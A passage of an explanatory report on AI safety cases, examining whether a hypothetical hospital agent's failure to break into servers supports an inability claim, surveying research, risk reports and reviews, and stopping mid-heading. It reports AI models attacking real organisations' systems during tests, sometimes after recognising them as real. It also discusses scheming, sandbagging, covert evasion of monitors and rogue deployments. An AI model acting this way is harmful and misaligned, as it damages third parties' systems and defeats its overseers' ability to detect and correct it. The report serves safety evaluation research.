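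Davidson and colleagues took these rough figures from other groups' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often narrow. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. This is somewhat reassuring for the hospital's developer, because an enhancement meant for help-desk work may do little for break-ins, but an attacker would choose one meant for break-ins.

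Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers add protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. They could not say how large the buffer should be, because they did not know how much several enhancements would improve a model when combined.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argued that pre-release tests are becoming less informative as more progress comes from outside the base model. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Once someone has developed a good scaffold, others can copy it freely. Goemans, Altman and colleagues accept that the base model still matters, but doubt that its developer can foresee everything that other people will build around it.

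It also describes "asset gain", which comes from combining a model with something its testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans, Altman and colleagues were thinking mainly of governments, and they say the gain is hard to estimate. A hospital has such assets too. An intruder would want its technical manuals, staff directory and network maps. The agent reads some of these every day, but the developer's practice server contains none of them.

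Most current models do not change their weights while in use, partly because learning new tasks this way tends to damage performance on old ones. If researchers solve that problem, an agent could gain abilities during the contract without anyone installing an update.

### What access to a computer adds

Tools designed for programming can help with other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models the same tasks in two conditions. In one, the model answered directly. In the other, it had an isolated virtual computer on which it could run commands, edit files and use the internet. The models had no extra training, and none of the tasks was a coding task. The table gives the change in score, in points, when the model had the computer:

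| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
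| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of compounds from their names alone. It found and installed a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. Having a computer let the model do more chemistry, even though its weights contained no more chemical knowledge than before.

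Biomedicine was the exception, with an average change of about −0.4 points. The models took the fewest steps there, which Cheng, Huang and colleagues interpret as failing to make full use of the computer. So access to a terminal may help models less in weapons biology than in other subjects, at least until they learn to use it better.

The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the computer than without it in four of the six subjects. It took nearly twice as many steps as the stronger models and rarely did anything useful with them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files on the virtual computer. Its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3, and its chemistry score from 49.3 to 63.3, although the training targeted neither subject. Without the computer, its mathematics score rose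 only from 46.0 to 51.0. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the computer.

An update that only trained the hospital agent to use its terminal better could therefore improve its performance at anything a terminal helps with, including breaking into computer systems. The subject of the training tasks was again a poor predictor of what would transfer. Training the same small model on software engineering instead raised its mathematics score with the computer by only 4.0 points and lowered its physics score by 4.4.

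### Why the operating context is part of the claim

Whether an agent can break into servers depends on its model, scaffold, tools, permissions, information and available computation, and on the kind of server. The claim "the agent cannot break into servers" is incomplete without these details. If a deployer, such as a hospital, changes any of them, the developer is making a new claim, which the old tests may not support.

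A broader claim that covers any tools an intruder might connect to a copy of the model still has a context, but it is the attacker's rather than the hospital's.

A developer can also be wrong about the context from the start. The scope of a safety case records what the developer believes the agent can reach, which may differ from what it can actually reach.

### Tests that were not isolated

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth such incident, from January. The models involved were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

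Each model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. While looking for the flag, the models came across real systems and attacked them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the July report had not detected the activity themselves.

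Other precautions depended on the belief that the tests were isolated. The models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released products. This is normal in such tests, but safe only if the test is isolated. The prompts also did not say which systems were in scope. One mistake about the network therefore disabled several protections at once, and a developer who had counted them as independent would have badly overestimated their combined strength.

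The models did not reliably correct for the mistake. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, and continued anyway. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. In similar reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated, and that the models had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. This matters for a safety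 case because properly isolating the tests would fix the operational failure but not the models' behaviour.

Anthropic's tests before release also did not predict the behaviour. They had not included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise really was a simulation.

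The records were also difficult to search. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep an internal cybersecurity test off the internet and then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also reported that a misconfigured test at Irregular had let its models reach the public internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. A safety case therefore needs to establish what a model can reach, but that is not enough on its own.

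These were all cybersecurity tests, and in Anthropic's four incidents the models were instructed to break into something. The tests are evidence of what can happen when the operating context differs from the one the testers assumed, but they do not show cross-domain transfer, in which training in one domain produces skill in another.

The hospital's developer makes a similar assumption when it says the terminal reaches only the help-desk servers. If a technician connects one of those servers to the wider network, the safety case will be wrong from that day, even though nobody has changed the agent.

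### Whether safe behaviour carries over

If training in one domain carries over poorly to others, this can weaken a safety case as well as support it, because safety training may also carry over poorly. Suppose a developer has trained a hospital's agent to check with staff before it restarts a server, and the hospital then connects the agent to the pharmacy's records. The agent may not check before it changes a prescription.

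This objection does not affect the inability claim, which does not depend on how the agent chooses to behave. But if a new tool or an update makes the agent capable of serious harm, the developer will have to rely on the agent's good behaviour. The developer would then want safe behaviour to transfer well and ability to transfer poorly, but recent research suggests that the opposite is more likely.

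Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour can be harder to extend to new tasks because of what safety requires, and not only because of poor training methods. They prove a version of this for a simple kind of control problem. In its smallest form, a system has a state *x*, a single number that changes at each step:

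next *x* = *ax* + *u* + *dw*

Here *u* is the controller's action, *w* is a disturbance, and *a* and *d* are fixed numbers. The task sets how heavily deviations of *x* from zero are penalised. For each task, an "unsafe" controller chooses *u* using the rule that works best on average under random disturbances, while a "safe" one uses the rule that works best against the worst disturbance.

Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply the two rules change as the task changes. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the rule to the change in the task that caused it. When the constant is high, two similar tasks can require very different behaviour, so examples from one are a poor guide to the other.

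Under certain technical conditions, the theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio of the safe rule's constant to the unsafe rule's. In the one-number system, with the penalty for acting set to 1, that bound is 1/(6*a*) for positive *a*. If *a* is 0.01, the safe rule's constant is at least about 17 times the unsafe rule's. If *a* is 0.2, the bound is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is harder to learn. In simulations, however, the safe rule's constant was consistently higher, even when the technical conditions did not hold.

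The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, and measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. The errors are comparable only within a setting:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe: avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
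| | Safe: copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language-model agent managing customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The customer-records agent is the closest to the hospital's. It was a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, trained to imitate a teacher, GPT-5.2, with or without safety instructions such as warning the user about an invalid email address. On new tasks, the agent's error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. This difference is clear but far smaller than in the control problem that the theorem covers. The error also measures how far the agent departs from its teacher, and an agent can depart from a safe teacher without doing anything dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, and agents that learn by trial and error might generalise differently.

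#### Safety training that survived later training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which a second model scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for an increase in a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not give the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user for the dose.

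Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion weights first on safety and then on helpfulness, and compared them with copies trained on only one of the two. The share of the safety gain that survived is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut measured the share of the safety gain from safety training that remained after later helpfulness training. The average share was 0.84 at each of two training settings, with results for individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. For example, the share would be 0.84 if the safety scores were 2.5 after safety training only, 1.5 after helpfulness training only and 2.34 after both. But helpfulness gains almost disappeared after later safety training.

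The two studies are compatible because Slutzky and colleagues asked whether safe behaviour learned on some tasks extends to others, while Plaut asked whether safe behaviour survives more training on the same kind of task. After an update meant to make it more helpful, the hospital agent might still check before restarting a server, yet never have learned to check before changing a prescription.

Plaut found that safety training also improved the models' behaviour on tasks that were not in their training. This doesn't contradict Slutzky and colleagues, who found only that safe behaviour was harder to generalise. Plaut's new tasks also came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Plaut's results look more like theirs when the tasks differ more from the training. The four models had already had safety training from their developers, but they scored poorly on safety in ToolEmu until Plaut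 trained them on it.

The 84% figure gives the hospital's developer some reason to expect that ordinary updates won't erase safe habits. But it comes from one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective. The figure is also little evidence that those habits would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. In earlier studies of chatbots, a small number of harmful training examples undid safety training.

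## How published safety cases have used inability claims

Researchers published templates for inability arguments in 2024. Anthropic has since used such arguments in several risk reports, and METR has reviewed many of them. Nearly all of this work supports inability claims either by testing directly for the dangerous ability or by showing that a model is unreliable at any long task. There is very little precedent for the hospital developer's argument that the agent lacks a skill because it was trained in a different domain.

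### The 2024 templates

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard inability argument in six steps:

1. A red team (people who think like attackers) works out how users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
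4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks need.
5. The system will keep failing throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with the users and the system.

The hospital agent's 20 failures on the practice server cover only part of step 3. The other steps mostly extend test results to things nobody tested. In step 2, the reviewer must accept that an agent that fails on the practice server would also fail on real ones. Step 4 also leaves a gap, because Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on worked demonstrations the best method available but treat failure as strong evidence only about strategies the demonstrations contain. Step 5 extends today's results to next spring's agent, and step 6 covers plans the red team never thought of.

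None of the steps depends on what the developer originally trained the system to do. The argument would be the same for a model that had been trained on hacking for months and still failed.

Weak transfer could also undermine step 2, since an agent that fails to break into the practice server might still break into a different one. The hospital's developer therefore needs attack skills to be closely linked to each other but only loosely linked to help-desk skills. Both could be true, since attacking a practice server is more like attacking a real server than handling a printer ticket is. But Claude Opus 5 improved far more at writing browser exploits than at multi-stage attacks, so attack skills may not be closely linked.

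Goemans and colleagues wrote a template of the argument for cyberattacks. It starts with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, with separate tasks for finding flaws and exploiting them, and runs them in several ways, which may include automated tests and trials with people. The system passes if it does not let one class of attacker perform as well as the class above.

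For the hospital, the attacker might be a records clerk with some technical skill, and the target might be a patient database. The developer would give the agent to a group of such clerks and compare their results with those of apprentices. The 20 solo attempts don't show how that comparison would turn out.

The template depends on what Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim that is hard to check with an easier one. For example, "the system is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the system failed this set of vulnerability tasks". Each substitution needs a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. The template also has a place for "defeaters", stated reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. An obvious defeater for the hospital agent is that its base model learned about attacks in pretraining.

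Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because they thought nobody could reliably check a numerical one. They offered their template as a proof of concept that did not guarantee safety. Like Clymer and colleagues, they based their argument on direct testing.

### Safety cases in 2025

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applied direct testing to "scheming", in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim that conflicts with its developer's. The researchers tested two abilities that they believed scheming requires: understanding its own situation, and reasoning about how to get around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully once deployed, and made this case for the Gemini models of the time. The proxy tasks are sensibly chosen because they target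 abilities that a scheming model supposedly needs. The case fails if a model can scheme without one of these abilities, or if the tests don't bring out the model's full abilities.

#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* covered harmful actions that a model might take on its own, without a person intending harm. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe in this way. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than "tens of minutes of autonomous action", that it could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

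The first reason is general unreliability. Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4 often made clear errors even in small software projects, where the company had put the most effort into eliciting its abilities. A model that fails there would probably also fail at a long plan for sabotage. The hospital developer can't use this argument because it depends on the model being unreliable even at the work it does best, and the hospital is paying for an agent that does its trained work reliably.

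The second reason rested partly on three tests of whether Opus 4 could do something unwanted without leaving clear evidence. The model did poorly. On one test, Anthropic could not get competent performance even with some small-scale fine-tuning. But the company said it was "not highly confident in our elicitation on any of these tasks". Anthropic also relied on the model's resemblance to earlier models, which had not managed such things either.

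Anthropic recognised that unreliability protects less against harm from a single action than against harm that requires a long plan. At the hospital, for example, an agent that fails at every hour-long task could still reset a doctor's password for the impostor in two minutes.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low and that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. However, METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model complete many hour-long software tasks reliably. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, because such scaffolds are impractical and sabotage would probably take far more ability than hour-long software tasks.

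METR had more serious doubts about the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply, and METR suggested stating a task length. METR also thought the model could in theory reason in simple, "instinctual" ways towards a bad goal without this being obvious from the tests. METR considered this unlikely in practice, but warned that Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's behaviour and about monitoring.

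Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model might deliberately do badly on tests of general ability. Anthropic thought this would rarely help the model, because an unreliable model gets less access and fewer chances to cause harm. METR replied that a model could benefit from misleading researchers about its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity. If METR is right, a model's apparent lack of motive to underperform isn't enough to show that poor results on ordinary work reflect its real abilities.

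METR's review improved the final report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The pilot was a practice run, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which it would rely on such an argument under its policy.

#### GPT-5

In August 2025, METR used software time horizons to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short, by some margin, of the capabilities needed for catastrophic harm. This is closer to Anthropic's argument from unreliability than to an argument from weak transfer, because METR treated performance on software tasks as a guide to what the model could do in other domains.

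That makes the argument sensitive to differences between domains. METR had found a month earlier that models had longer horizons in some domains than in software, so a software horizon is not necessarily an upper limit for other domains. The margin also shrinks over time. If a harmful plan needed a horizon ten times longer than the model's, and horizons doubled every four months, the margin would be gone in about 13 months.

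METR's argument also depended on facts that only the developer knew. METR used an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 and later gave Anthropic a similar one, asking the company to confirm assumptions behind METR's conclusion. A hospital could likewise ask its supplier to confirm assumptions about what the pretraining data contains.

### Harder cases in early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its own safety policy. Anthropic repeated the pilot's main arguments that the model had limited reliability on complex tasks and could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. It again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", according to *Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report* (SolaScript, 2026).

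METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the weeks in which people had already used Opus 4.6 without serious trouble. That record is good evidence that the model did not often misbehave in obvious ways, but much weaker evidence about hidden misbehaviour, which would not have appeared in it. METR reviewed a revised version of the report in March and again thought that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly overall but could have analysed some of it further.

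Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered catastrophic risk from all the company's models, including the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk, even after the company answered more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), prompted by the April release of Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its safety case now relied partly on a control argument based on monitoring. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. An attacker needs only one weak component, and testing one component provides little evidence about the others.

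METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the developer's permission or knowledge. URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), says that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start minimal rogue deployments.

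METR relied on direct tests of the agents and records of their behaviour. In a test of getting around oversight, the agents scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts. METR also examined 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios, but real attempts may be easier or harder to catch. METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable. It instead asked how far such a deployment could get and whether people would notice it.

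### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August report describes the company's models as of 15 July and covers three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment applies mainly to Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. The misalignment threat is that a model with access to an organisation's systems or decisions could tamper with them and make later catastrophic harm more likely.

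#### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's first claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes covert capabilities as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate it and limit harm. This is an inability argument, although "unlikely" is weaker than "cannot". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the claim with direct tests, in which the models did poorly at concealing their reasoning and actions. Anthropic does not use weak transfer from coding or any other trained domain as evidence in its case.

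Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model across a wide range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

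*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* matches these terms to Anthropic's claims as follows:

| Misalignment | Chance | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not stated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

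Claim 1 doesn't appear in the table, but most of the entries depend on it. For instance, Anthropic argues in Claim 3 that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because the company has not seen it in earlier, similar models. That is good evidence only if the company would have noticed such misalignment, and a misaligned model that could undermine oversight might leave the same records as an aligned one.

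Claim 5 has the same weakness. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need several attempts, that monitors would cover many of them and catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. Suppose monitors see 20 attempts and have an independent 20% chance of catching each one. They would miss all 20 about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If the model's ability to act covertly cut the chance of catching each attempt to 1%, they would miss all 20 about 82% of the time.

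The three rows of the table are therefore not independent estimates. If Claim 1 is wrong, several of the low numbers are too low. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. As Mowshowitz notes, it also concedes that many later claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he isn't much reassured by the tests, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it was being tested. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it assumes, since it found the intrusions in its own cybersecurity tests only by searching old records. Those incidents weaken the assumption that the company would quickly see what its models did in the open, though they don't show that the models were covert.

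Part of Claim 4 rests on a more familiar kind of inability. Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. This resembles Järviniemi's point that escaping containment takes many separate skills. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls Anthropic's reasoning more of a heuristic than an argument. The reasoning also becomes less convincing with each new model, because it depends on models staying unreliable at long tasks.

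#### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm, which fall into four pairs. A model could interfere with safety research, leave behind code or data that would help a future misaligned model, escape the company's control, or do damage at other AI developers and in governments. Anthropic argues that each pathway contributes little risk and that any pathway it missed would add little more. Claim 7 is a version of the hospital developer's premise 4, that the developer knows all the serious routes to the harm.

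The pilot report had nine pathways. The one since dropped is a model leaking proprietary information to sabotage its developer, which was the pathway Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. The change may be justified, since Anthropic had also called this pathway the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. But it shows that a list of pathways depends on decisions about what counts as catastrophic as well as on findings about what models can do.

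*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument for Claim 7 unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of other pathways and found none. Mowshowitz raises the sharper objection that Anthropic's success with these eight pathways is no guide to how it would cope with one it hadn't foreseen, because it prepared for these eight after thinking of them. A fair sample would consist of threats that nobody at the company had specifically prepared for.

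He gives the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems as an example. He argues that much of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do, while Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm. The hospital's list would have the same problem if it contained only deliberate attacks. An agent that disabled a security setting to clear a difficult ticket could open the network to intruders without any ability or intent to attack it.

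#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. In Mowshowitz's reading, the risk would still be very low if one accepted all of Anthropic's claims, but the company raised its rating because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its argument even where they didn't show that its models had a new ability.

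Doubt about whether an argument is sound can easily matter more than the risk calculated within it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is not. With a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 2 in 100,000. Raising that chance to 10% raises the overall risk to about 11 in 100,000, even though the risk calculated within the argument is still 1 in 100,000.

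According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, when Anthropic published the report it had not yet reviewed the records of the AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Mowshowitz also gives a simpler reason why the rating could not have stayed at "very low". Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in Claim 8, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

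#### Tests that no longer register progress

A separate part of the report covers AI research, where Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress before AI began to accelerate it. The company judged that its models had not reached this threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

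An inability argument needs a test that the model can fail. Once models score near the top, the test can show that they have passed a certain level but not how far beyond it they are. Anthropic then has to use less direct measures, which can disagree. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which he takes to be about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

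Anthropic bases its judgement about AI research on tests of what its models can do and estimates of how fast the company is progressing. Weak transfer would be an odd argument here, since Anthropic trains its models for much of the work that AI research involves.

#### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the two parts of the report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A review on these terms can find gaps in reasoning, such as too much dependence on Claim 1, but it can't independently establish whether the tests behind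 Claim 1 were sound.

METR also had extensive non-public data for the part on AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR could accept that the risk was low without accepting that the models were below the threshold, so the low-risk conclusion no longer needed to rest on inability.

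Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds for AI research and new biological weapons in the same report. Developers may have good reasons to reword thresholds as they learn more. Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he would prefer them to honour it anyway. A reviewer comparing inability claims from different years needs to check whether the threshold has changed.

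### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as AI systems became more powerful, developers would rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness. Anthropic wrote in its pilot report that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, forecast in 2025 that inability arguments would soon fail.

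An inability argument fails when someone shows that the model has the ability, or when the developer no longer has grounds for saying that the model lacks it. In the second case the developer says it "cannot rule out" the ability, meaning that the evidence is inconclusive and the model may still be unable to do the harm. The practical result for a safety case is much the same, because the developer bears the burden of proof and has to add safeguards either way.

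The forecast has come true most clearly in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview demonstrated the ability. By August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer could still use the template from Goemans and colleagues for a small or specialised model, but a leading general-purpose model would fail at the template's conventional attacks stage.

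In biology, the forecast has partly come true. Anthropic no longer rules out that its best models could help people make known kinds of biological weapons. But it still argues that the models can't replace the experts needed to make new kinds, citing weaknesses found in tests.

Anthropic says its July models were below the threshold for AI research ability, but METR thinks they may have been above the early warning level. Both consider the risk low, but the claim that the models lack this ability has become hard to defend with the available tests.

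The inability argument has lasted longest for covert sabotage, and Anthropic still relies on it in Claim 1. But the company has weakened it, from claiming that Opus 4 was "not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning" on complex tasks to claiming that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. It also relies on monitoring and on evidence about how its models behave. Shlegeris's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about covert sabotage if it meant that developers would abandon the argument, but largely right if it meant that inability would no longer be enough by itself.

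## How much a failure to transfer is worth, and what would strengthen the case

The hospital agent failed its break-in test either because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and the test missed it. Under Bayes' rule, a failed test lowers the probability assigned before testing that the agent has the ability (the prior). The size of the reduction depends on the miss rate, which is the probability that a test shows no dangerous ability when the model has it.

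The following numbers are only illustrative. Imagine 1,000 agents like the hospital's, of which 200 can break into servers, so the prior is 20%. Of the 800 that cannot, 98%, or 784, fail the test, and the rest pass through some accident such as a leaked solution. With a miss rate of 30%, 60 of the 200 able agents fail too. That makes 844 failures, and 60 of those agents, about 7%, can break in. For a prior *p* and a miss rate *m*, the probability after a failed test is

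*pm* / (*pm* + 0.98(1 − *p*))

| Miss rate | Probability of the ability, from a 20% prior | From a 60% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 48% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 31% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 7.1% |

Someone impressed by Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software might start with a 60% estimate that the agent can break in. If a test with a 5% miss rate then finds no such ability, the estimate only falls to 7%. A safety case should therefore state its prior and show the result under a less favourable one.

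A 5% miss rate assumes serious fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives some reason to think such a rate is achievable. One team built password-locked models, and another team tried to tell which models were hiding abilities. The second team judged only one of five models correctly, or two of five when it could train them. But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the hidden ability in every model that had one. For open-ended tasks, which include many real attacks, good demonstrations may not exist.

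The developer could use the same password method to estimate its own testers' miss rate, but it would need many locked copies of the agent. For the developer to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the testers would have to unlock 59 copies in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05.

### What weak transfer adds

Evidence of weak transfer changes the prior. Suppose that 15 points of the 20% prior are the chance that the agent learned to break into servers in pretraining, and the other 5 are the chance that help-desk training taught it. If the developer compared copies of the base model and proved that help-desk training added nothing, the 5 points would be eliminated and the prior would fall to 15/95, or about 16%. If the agent then failed a test with a 30% miss rate, the probability that it could break into servers would be 5.4%, compared with 7.1% without the transfer evidence. Improving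 the test until its miss rate was 5% would lower that 7.1% to 1.3%, even without the transfer evidence.

Evidence of weak transfer is worth more if the developer has good reason to think that pretraining taught the agent almost nothing about attacks. If pretraining accounted for 1 percentage point of the 20% prior and help-desk training for the other 19, proof of zero transfer would lower the prior to about 1.2% without any break-in test. Weak transfer is therefore worth most when combined with domain exclusion, which is hard to apply to network security.

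### Several tests with one fault

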